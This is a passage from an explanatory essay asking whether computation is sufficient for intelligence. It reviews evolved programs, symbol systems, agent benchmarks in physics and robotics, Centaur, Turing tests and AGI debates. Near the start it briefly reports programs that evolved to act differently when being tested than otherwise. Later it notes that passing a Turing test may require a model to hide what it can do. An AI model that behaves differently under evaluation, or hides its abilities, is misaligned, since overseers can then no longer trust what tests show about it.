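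He could reply that modelling is worthwhile once circumstances vary, and the Z80 programs offer some support for this. When Cicala and colleagues penalised long calculations, programs evolved that distinguished a test from a meeting with another program and ran different code in each case. This is a very small step towards intelligence, but the loop alone had not produced it.

If intelligence is defined as computation alone, then the copying loop, the tank of water and the lamp with the pull cord all count as intelligent. Wolfram comes close to accepting this. But such a definition doesn't distinguish between a slime mould that escapes from a trap and a tank of water that ripples when a motor runs.

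A computationalist can avoid this problem, as with Block's lookup machine, by specifying which computations make a system intelligent. These experiments don't count against that approach. The successes of bacteria and slime moulds depend on rules that we can state without naming their molecules, and none of these studies found an intelligent system that doesn't compute. But computing power alone looks like the wrong criterion. SUBLEQ can express any program, yet the soup of programs written in it never produced even a copying loop. A bacterium finds food by following a rule that takes little more than one equation to state.

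## What working AI systems show about computation and intelligence

A more direct way to find out whether computation can produce intelligence is to build a computer that does something intelligent. Many people think engineers have now done so. Their reasoning, the argument from construction, is short:

1. Today's AI systems do what they do by computation alone.
2. Some of what they do is intelligent.
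3. So computation can be sufficient for intelligence.

The conclusion is only that some computations are enough. A copying loop or a tank of water may still carry out the wrong ones.

### Newell and Simon's symbol systems

In 1976, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures built from symbols, such as formulas, and can create, copy and change them. The symbols can stand for things in the world or for processes.

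Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that symbol manipulation is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and they treated this as an empirical claim. As evidence that it is sufficient, they pointed to programs that solved problems by searching through possible steps. Their own program, Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. As evidence that it is necessary, they relied on experiments in which people thought aloud while solving puzzles and seemed to search in a similar way.

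The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since the 1960s that everyday intelligence doesn't work like this. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, but an experienced driver responds to the hill, the traffic and the sound of the engine without consulting any rule. If we tried to write the skill down, every rule would need exceptions, and more rules to say when those exceptions applied. Dreyfus was less reliable about particular tasks. He was sceptical about computer chess, and in 1967 a chess program beat him.

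He was largely right about hand-written rules. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering millions of common-sense facts into a computer and didn't produce general intelligence. Neural networks did much better. They learn what a cat looks like, or when a sentence sounds rude, from examples instead of being given rules. The result is more like the experienced driver's skill than the learner's rule.

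This counts against the claim that intelligence requires the kind of symbol system Newell and Simon had in mind. They could reply that a network running on a digital computer is still a symbol system, because the computer stores its connection strengths as strings of digits, but this would weaken their hypothesis to the claim that intelligence requires computation, since those digits stand for numbers rather than things like cats or manners.

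The broader claim is unaffected, because a network's arithmetic follows a rule that we can state without describing the chips that carry it out. Language models also still use symbols, since they write out intermediate steps in words and write and run programs. Dreyfus was more hopeful about networks than about rules, but he and his brother Stuart argued in 1988 that a network would have to have something like our needs and our body to generalise as we do.

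### Whether computation does all the work

The AI systems that now do the most impressive work are agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, passes its commands to other programs, keeps records and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. Both parts compute, and engineers can move them to a different make of chip without changing what the agent can do.

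People also supply the training text, set the task and often check the result, so the first premise is true only of what happens between the system receiving a task and finishing it. That is enough to support a claim about how the finished system works, but not about where its abilities came from.

### What the systems could do at the end of 2026

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested agents on a different kind of problem, research calculations in physics. The researchers asked specialists for problems with unpublished answers that were easy to check and hard to guess, and collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

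One problem concerns a type of black hole in four dimensions. An agent has to work out from a terse description that an earlier paper treated a similar case in five dimensions. It then has to adapt that paper's equations and solve them numerically, avoiding errors at the edges, where the equations break down. A physicist who had co-written the earlier paper took about a day to solve the problem.

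OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web it got 92%, as did Anthropic's Opus 5.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, got 54% with the web and 50% without. Some contributors had used AI tools when preparing their problems, so a few answers may have leaked, but leaks are unlikely to explain scores this high.

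The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means extending a known result with known techniques. A physicist also has to build theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations. Agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves.

Agents can also work on a single task for hours. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which gives them whole research tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and 194 tool uses per task. About one run in twenty took more than five hours.

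Controlling a body is harder. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Choosing the robot's movements was a real control problem, even though the robot moved no real objects.

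How well a language model controls a robot depends greatly on how people connect the two. In earlier tests at Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained beforehand. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that language models are slow between commands. These results don't count against computational explanations of cognition, since the controller computes too. They do suggest that the computations suited to physics problems differ from those suited to balance, which is roughly what we would expect from an animal's nervous system.

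The high scores in physics don't show that agents can devise new methods, because solving the test problems "does not require great originality", as Chandra and colleagues put it. The proofs in mathematics are better evidence that they can.

If intelligence is competence at solving problems across varied and new situations, the second premise of the argument from construction is true. The physics problems were new and varied, and nobody could have stored the answers in advance as the programmers of Block's lookup machine did. The trouble with robots' joints shows that this intelligence has gaps, as every person's does. Someone who defines intelligence as a property of living things will reject the premise whatever the scores are.

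### Whether the intelligence is borrowed

A more interesting objection is that, even if we accept the scores, the intelligence behind them belongs to people. Ada Lovelace raised an early version in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (reprinted in olivia.science's *Critical AI*). In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) takes a related view, arguing that AI is best seen as a relationship between people and technology in which artefacts *appear* to do human cognitive labour. On her account, an abacus appears to do mental arithmetic, and an alarm clock appears to do the job of the person who used to wake workers by knocking on their windows.

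In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, the psychologist Gopnik (2026) compares language models to stone soup, from the folk tale in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and the villagers improve it by adding carrots, onions and meat. The stone is the learning program, and the added ingredients are the books, articles and conversations that millions of people wrote. In 2025 Gopnik and three colleagues argued in *Science* that large models are cultural technologies, like print or markets, which let people use what other people know.

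The physics test offers some support for this. Many of the problems need formulas from published papers, yet most agents did nearly as well without access to the papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have effectively memorised large parts of the literature, which human physicists wrote.

But a library contains the same papers and can't adapt an equation from five dimensions to four. Physicists also learn almost everything they know from other people, and we don't credit their intelligence to their teachers. We would credit the source if someone copied out a teacher's answer, or relayed moves between two grandmasters like Block's chess player. The intelligence is the system's own if it can use what it has learned on a problem its sources didn't solve, and the unpublished problems tested that.

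AI systems can sometimes learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and went on to beat the strongest existing programs. People gave it the rules and wrote the learning program, but showed it no human games. AlphaZero's competence was narrow, so it doesn't prove that a machine could become broadly intelligent without human culture, which no machine or human has done.

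If people secretly supplied an AI system's answers while it worked, its success would not be evidence about computation. The mechanical "Turk", for example, appeared to play chess in the eighteenth century, but was operated by a person hiding inside. The physics agents relied on people's earlier work, but received no human hints during the test. In one version, they also had no internet connection.

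The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument from construction, since a computing system can do intelligent work after learning from an intelligent species. But it leaves open whether any feasible computation could have produced that intelligence without such a species, unless we count evolution itself as a computation, as Agüera y Arcas does.

### A language model of human choices

Even if a machine is intelligent because it computes, we might learn nothing from it about how people think. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) quotes Chandra Sripada's more hopeful suggestion that language models and people may converge on some of the same principles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt to learn about human thought from a language model, Centaur, which was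 built to predict what people do in psychology experiments.

Researchers turned 160 experiments into text. The text records the instructions, 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and what happened after each choice. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict the choices. They left its original connections unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

Accuracy was measured by averaging −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. On people whose data were not used to train Centaur, it scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and existing psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychological models. Centaur beat the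 psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared.

Centaur also predicted people's choices in some experiments that differed from the versions it was trained on. One experiment, the two-step task, asks people to choose between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. On the planet, the player picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Suppose a spaceship makes one of its rare trips and the player finds treasure. A player who acts from habit will take the same spaceship again, while one who plans will take the other, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. People do some of each, and so did Centaur when it played. Binz and colleagues had trained it on the spaceship version, but it also predicted choices in a version with magic carpets better than competing models did.

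Centaur's internal states also predicted people's brain scans during this task better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which they say still has to be developed.

### Why matching behaviour isn't enough

Several research groups soon found ways in which Centaur differs from a person. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to answer J every time. A person would then answer J, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, and did so better than the psychological models. On two of the four tasks, it outperformed them even when given only the list of earlier choices. Centaur did best with the original text, so the text did affect its predictions, but some of its success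 came from patterns such as people's tendency to repeat their choices.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people did, and the people in the transcripts hadn't obeyed any order to answer J. Ignoring the order was therefore a good way to predict their answers, but participants don't use instructions that way.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. In one game, one of two options pays off 80% of the time for 50 rounds, and then the odds switch. A model that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, but if it plays the game itself, it will never change options. When Centaur played with its own earlier choices as input, it adapted weakly after the switch, and in some runs not at all. Llama, the model Centaur is based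 on, was worse at prediction but behaved more naturally.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in a task where the number of remaining choices varies, and reported that it explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues tested it on the same task and found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left. The two groups measured exploration differently, so both reports could be accurate, but Centaur's resemblance to people is evidently fragile.

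Centaur, an AI model of the human mind, can also perform too well to match human behavior. In tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it recalled too many digits and reacted at superhuman speed. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which "digital twins", models of particular people, failed to reproduce those people's views.

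Better training might fix any of these faults, but it would not answer the objection in *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025). A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall the longer we leave them. Centaur doesn't rule out any such results, because the same training would let it fit almost any regular data, human or not. It therefore models behaviour without specifying a mechanism for it.

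Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to make this criticism measurable. They list four features of how people do the two-step task, according to the standard theory: people learn a little from each result, plan using the odds of reaching each planet, keep information in mind between steps, and can hold only a few items at once. They judge that Centaur shares only the ability to keep information in mind. Their criterion for learning is strict, since they count it only if the model's connections change during the game, and Centaur can instead use the record of earlier results in its text.

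They also tried to match Centaur's accuracy with general language models that had no training on the psychology data. They gave these models a file describing the game's rewards. The table converts the scores into the probability that each system typically gave to people's actual choices. The two groups estimated these probabilities differently, so small gaps mean little.

| System | Probability given to the actual choice |
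|---|---|
| Centaur | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with the reward file | 58% |
| Psychological model | 54% |
| Original Llama 3.1 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without the current round's results | 51% |
| Guessing | 50% |

In the second row, the file given to the ordinary language model showed which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which the human players couldn't know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information, most of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared. So the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary language model predicts people as well as Centaur does from the same information, or that Centaur's special training was hardly needed. It does support the point Da Pelo and colleagues most need, that a system can score well by using information no human player had.

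Their test with brain scans has a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced numbers that correlated at 0.93 with activity across 14 brain regions, but the researchers had shown it an example of the typical pattern, and they acknowledge that it may simply have copied the example. A high correlation across regions is therefore easy to get and is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Binz and colleagues, however, used a different and more demanding method.

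Centaur can still help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues used it to study how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple model got wrong, since these showed that the simple model had left something unexplained. In these cases people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers changed the simple model to combine the number of good ratings with the reliability of the experts, and it then fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The explanation is in the revised model, which anyone can read.

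### From sufficient to necessary

Even if the argument from construction succeeds completely, it shows only that computing in the right way is sufficient for intelligence, not that every intelligent system computes. Da Pelo and colleagues compare AI to aeroplanes, which fly by very different means from birds. An engine and fixed wings are sufficient for flight, but birds fly without them.

Newell and Simon looked for separate evidence from people because a program's success at a task doesn't show that people do it the same way. But the success of AI does weaken one common argument against computationalism, that the brain must do something other than compute because no computation could hold a conversation or find an original proof. AI systems can now do both, so critics have to name another ability or find a different kind of evidence.

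A computationalist can also use the comparison with flight to support their view. Birds and aeroplanes both stay up by pushing air downwards. Perhaps computation is likewise a principle that all intelligent systems share, while neurons and computer chips are like feathers and propellers. This may be right, but we couldn't have learned how birds fly from aeroplanes alone, because someone had to measure how air moves around a bird's wing. For brains, the corresponding measurements are experiments like those on the fly's compass, and so far they cover only a small part of what brains do.

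## How to judge whether an artificial system is intelligent

A thermostat turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another. It computes in the broad sense, as do language models and anything else we might want to test. Finding that a system computes therefore can't count for or against its intelligence.

Whether an artificial system is intelligent depends on which computations it performs and how it performs them. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, argues that intelligence is a subset of all possible computations, and that the principles that distinguish it have yet to be found. He recommends looking for them in a system's mechanism rather than its behaviour, because behaviour varies endlessly with the surroundings. Until someone finds them, people have to judge a system by how it behaves, how it works inside, how widely and quickly it learns, or whether it is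 alive.

### Passing for a person

Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. The test doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, and the interrogator can raise any subject. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was not the pass mark.

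In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the one that seemed human. The researchers told some of the language models to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages and doesn't claim to know much. They also included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

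| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the 19-year-old | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the 19-year-old | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person almost three times out of four. If they had only been guessing, they would have chosen it about half the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed a similar test in Finnish.

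*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) found the opposite. With no time limit, only one participant mistook the machine for the person. Temtsin suggests that machines passed other tests because the time limits were short, since participants in this experiment needed more than five minutes. But the machine was GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so the difference in results may be due to the model rather than the time limit.

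Even a clear pass on the Turing test is hard to interpret. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people who agree that language models have passed still disagree about whether the models are intelligent. Jones and Bergen's results give some support to those who deny it. Playing a character doubled GPT-4.5's success, although it can't have made the model better at solving problems. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so to pass, a machine may have to hide what it can do.

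Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks can't fully explain why a machine passes the Turing test, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. They still conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly measure intelligence. Failing it is even weaker evidence about intelligence, since an intelligent Martian would probably fail too.

Problem-solving tests, such as the unpublished physics calculations, do not require imitation. They still measure only outputs, so a system like Block's lookup machine could in principle pass any of them if its builders had stored the right answers.

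### Looking at how the system works

Judging a system by its inner workings rules out the lookup machine. It is also useful in practice because two systems that have agreed on every question so far may disagree on the next one if they reach their answers differently. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) describes a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

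It is hard to say which inner workings a system needs to be intelligent. If we require those of a human brain, we rule out intelligent Martians, and we don't know enough about brains to apply the requirement. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models*, disagreements about what language and cognition are underlie the dispute over whether language models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns. Two researchers could therefore agree about every connection in a network and still disagree about whether it understands anything.

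Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, proposes a stricter rule, that to show a machine is intelligent we would need behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain. Language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without any mention of intelligence. But people would fail the same test if neuroscientists one day explained everything we do by the activity of our neurons. A computationalist expects intelligence to have a mechanism, so finding one can't be a reason to deny that a system is intelligent.

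### Adding up every possible task

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of breadth. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. An agent π then has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could run. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves its weight. The weights keep the total finite and give simpler environments more influence, much as scientists favour simpler hypotheses.

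Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three environments and two agents, a specialist in one board game and an all-rounder:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the same button every time | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Press two buttons in turn | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Play a board game | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.079. The all-rounder scores higher, at about 0.138, as we would want. But the specialist's perfect record at the board game adds less than a thousandth to its score. A real game might need a program of 1,000 bits, and its weight would then be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so no single complicated skill makes a noticeable difference to the total.

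As with AIXI, the ranking also depends on the computer that runs the programs, a point Bennett takes from Leike and Hutter. On a machine with the board game built in, the program for the game might be only 3 bits long and the program for the single button 10 bits. The specialist would then score 0.141 and the all-rounder 0.038. The choice of machine makes less proportional difference to the length of very long programs, but short programs have most of the weight in the score.

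Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Suppose one could, and that it was 100,000 bits long. With perhaps 1,000 more bits of instructions, it could go through all the environments in order, find the first one whose K is more than a million, and run it. That would make it a 101,000-bit program for an environment whose shortest program is more than a million bits long, which is a contradiction. We can sometimes find a short program for an environment, but in general we can't be sure there isn't a shorter one, because some of the candidates keep running and we can't always tell whether they will ever stop.

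Testers therefore have to use a sample of environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and allows for agents that work at different speeds. Sampling makes the idea usable, but the result depends on the sample. The test also measures only behaviour, so a table of stored responses large enough to act like an expert would get the expert's score.

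### Learning from little experience

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out his allowance for how unfamiliar the tasks are, the idea is roughly

intelligence = skill gained on new tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

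On this measure, a player who reaches a given standard in a new game after 20 moves is more intelligent than one who starts with the same knowledge and needs 2,000. The lookup machine scores zero because it never gains a skill.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put this into practice. In the third version (Chollet 2026), the player faces a series of unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no language and need only very basic knowledge. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

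That gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves. In one version of the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, had expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI systems. By 17 November, its results listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. Several smaller models released that autumn scored under 6%.

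ARC Prize doesn't conclude that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Another problem is that the test counts only moves within a game as experience and ignores everything the model read beforehand. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports the researcher Joscha Bach's view that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet. If we count training text, language models look like very slow learners. But if we also count the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped animal brains, it is unclear whether models or people have had more help.

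The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% when only the arrangements for its memory differed. This is a problem for any measure meant to score a model by itself, because the score depends on both the model and its surrounding software. Bennett's complaint that nobody can assess software apart from whatever runs it therefore applies in practice.

### Having something at stake

Some people think all these tests leave out the most important question, whether the system has goals of its own. For Dodig Crnkovic, the test is whether a system maintains itself. Unlike a slime mould that starves to death, a robot that runs out of power can be charged and switched on again. So the robot doesn't maintain itself in the way the slime mould does, though it may seem to come close if it returns to its charger when its battery runs low.

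This criterion is fairly easy to apply, and it gives a reason to attribute a goal to the slime mould and not to its owner. But it means that no achievement could change the verdict on a machine. Even a program that cured every disease would fail to meet a criterion that a slime mould meets without leaving its dish. Dodig Crnkovic softens this by allowing machines a derivative kind of intelligence. If having something at stake makes living things better at coping with new situations, a broad enough test of learning should show that.

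### Five systems compared

The table applies these criteria to five systems. The robot agent is a language model that controls a robot's body through other software.

| | Behaviour | Inner workings | Learning | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Controls the temperature | One fixed rule | None | No |
| Slime mould | Gets through mazes and out of traps | Tubes that widen with use, and a slime trail that works as memory | Adjusts to a regular rhythm | Yes |
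| Lookup machine | Converses sensibly for an hour | Matches text to stored replies | None | No |
| Language model | Passes short Turing tests and solves expert problems | Complex learned states, whose meaning is in dispute | Masters new games in few moves, after vast training | No |
| Robot agent | Converses like its language model but moves less reliably | A language model joined to a controller | Can improve by keeping notes and code | No |

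Under Wolfram's principle, there is no sharp line between the systems in this table, though the thermostat may be too simple to count. Agüera y Arcas would call the slime mould, the language model and the robot agent intelligent, because they predict. He could exclude the lookup machine, because it stores a reply to every remark and never needs to predict the next one. Chalmers could exclude it too, but his theory leaves open whether the language model and the robot agent are intelligent. Bennett excludes the lookup machine for a different reason. He points out that a lookup table can predict accurately once it contains every example, and he thinks intelligence depends on how few examples a system needs.

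Nearly everyone ranks the thermostat and the lookup machine lowest. The sharpest disagreement is over the slime mould and the language model. Dodig Crnkovic regards only the slime mould as cognitive, while anyone who judges by the range of problems solved will rank the language model far higher. The two sides could disagree about this even if they agreed on every entry in the table.

### The dispute over general intelligence

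In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of the term, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and don't require a system to be perfect, work like a brain or surpass people. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the university, they sort the evidence into three levels, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judge that the best models have reached the first two.

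Their main argument is that fairness requires us to judge machines as we judge other people, whom we credit with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that we do know that other people's heads resemble our own. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick glance is normally enough to recognize a piece of fruit, but it wouldn't be if we knew that the shop also stocked convincing imitations.

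Maudlin is right that a system's origin is relevant evidence, and that we should be more careful with machines. But he also says that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being as large as a lookup table. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The lookup table shows that good outputs don't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system that works quite differently is unintelligent.

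Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they reject the critics' demand that this include controlling a body. They call that demand an anthropocentric bias and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Story can accept that and still say that a being that can't control a body might be intelligent without meeting their definition. Chen and colleagues also deny that an intelligent system must set its own goals, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner replied that forming new goals in new situations may be part of what "general" means.

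In a direct reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that success on tests isn't the flexible competence the term originally meant. They add that the models struggle with long tasks, lack lasting goals and depend on people to set up and check their work, and that the models' proofs of open problems mostly recombine known techniques. Some of this is now out of date. By the end of 2026, AI systems had worked for hours on research problems, learned unfamiliar games faster than most people and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People still choose most of the problems, so the objection about goals is stronger than the one about ability.

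The argument started again in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker NVIDIA, said AGI (artificial general intelligence) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society complained that neither had given a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. In one definite proposal, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said a system that completed eight would be strong evidence of generality.

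Agüera y Arcas thinks the milestone passed years ago. He told Musser that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, sets a higher standard. He says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Yet a system that can do whatever Goertzel can do would easily meet Chen and colleagues' definition, so much of the dispute is about how high to set the standard.

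### What surveys find

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about the word "intelligence" of 303 researchers in fields including machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. They agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria. Only 29% thought that the language systems of the time were intelligent. Those who aimed to build intelligent systems were more likely to think so, perhaps because they know the systems better or because they want them to be intelligent.

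In a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that merely scaling up current models was unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. This result doesn't settle whether today's systems are intelligent, because developers have changed their training methods as well as their size. The survey also predates the models of 2026. It is better evidence of what researchers mean by intelligence than of which machines now have it.

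### Consciousness and moral status

Deciding that a machine is intelligent wouldn't settle whether it is conscious or whether we owe it anything. Seth accepts that some AI systems are already intelligent in some ways but doubts that they feel anything. Many philosophers think that a being matters morally if it can suffer, and a newborn baby can suffer although it can't solve puzzles. A machine might solve puzzles without being able to suffer. Philosophers surveyed in 2020 were much more doubtful about consciousness in existing machines than in future ones. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* records 1,785 respondents to the survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 82% rejected or leaned against the view that the AI systems of the day were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned towards it. For future systems, 39% were in favour and 27% against.
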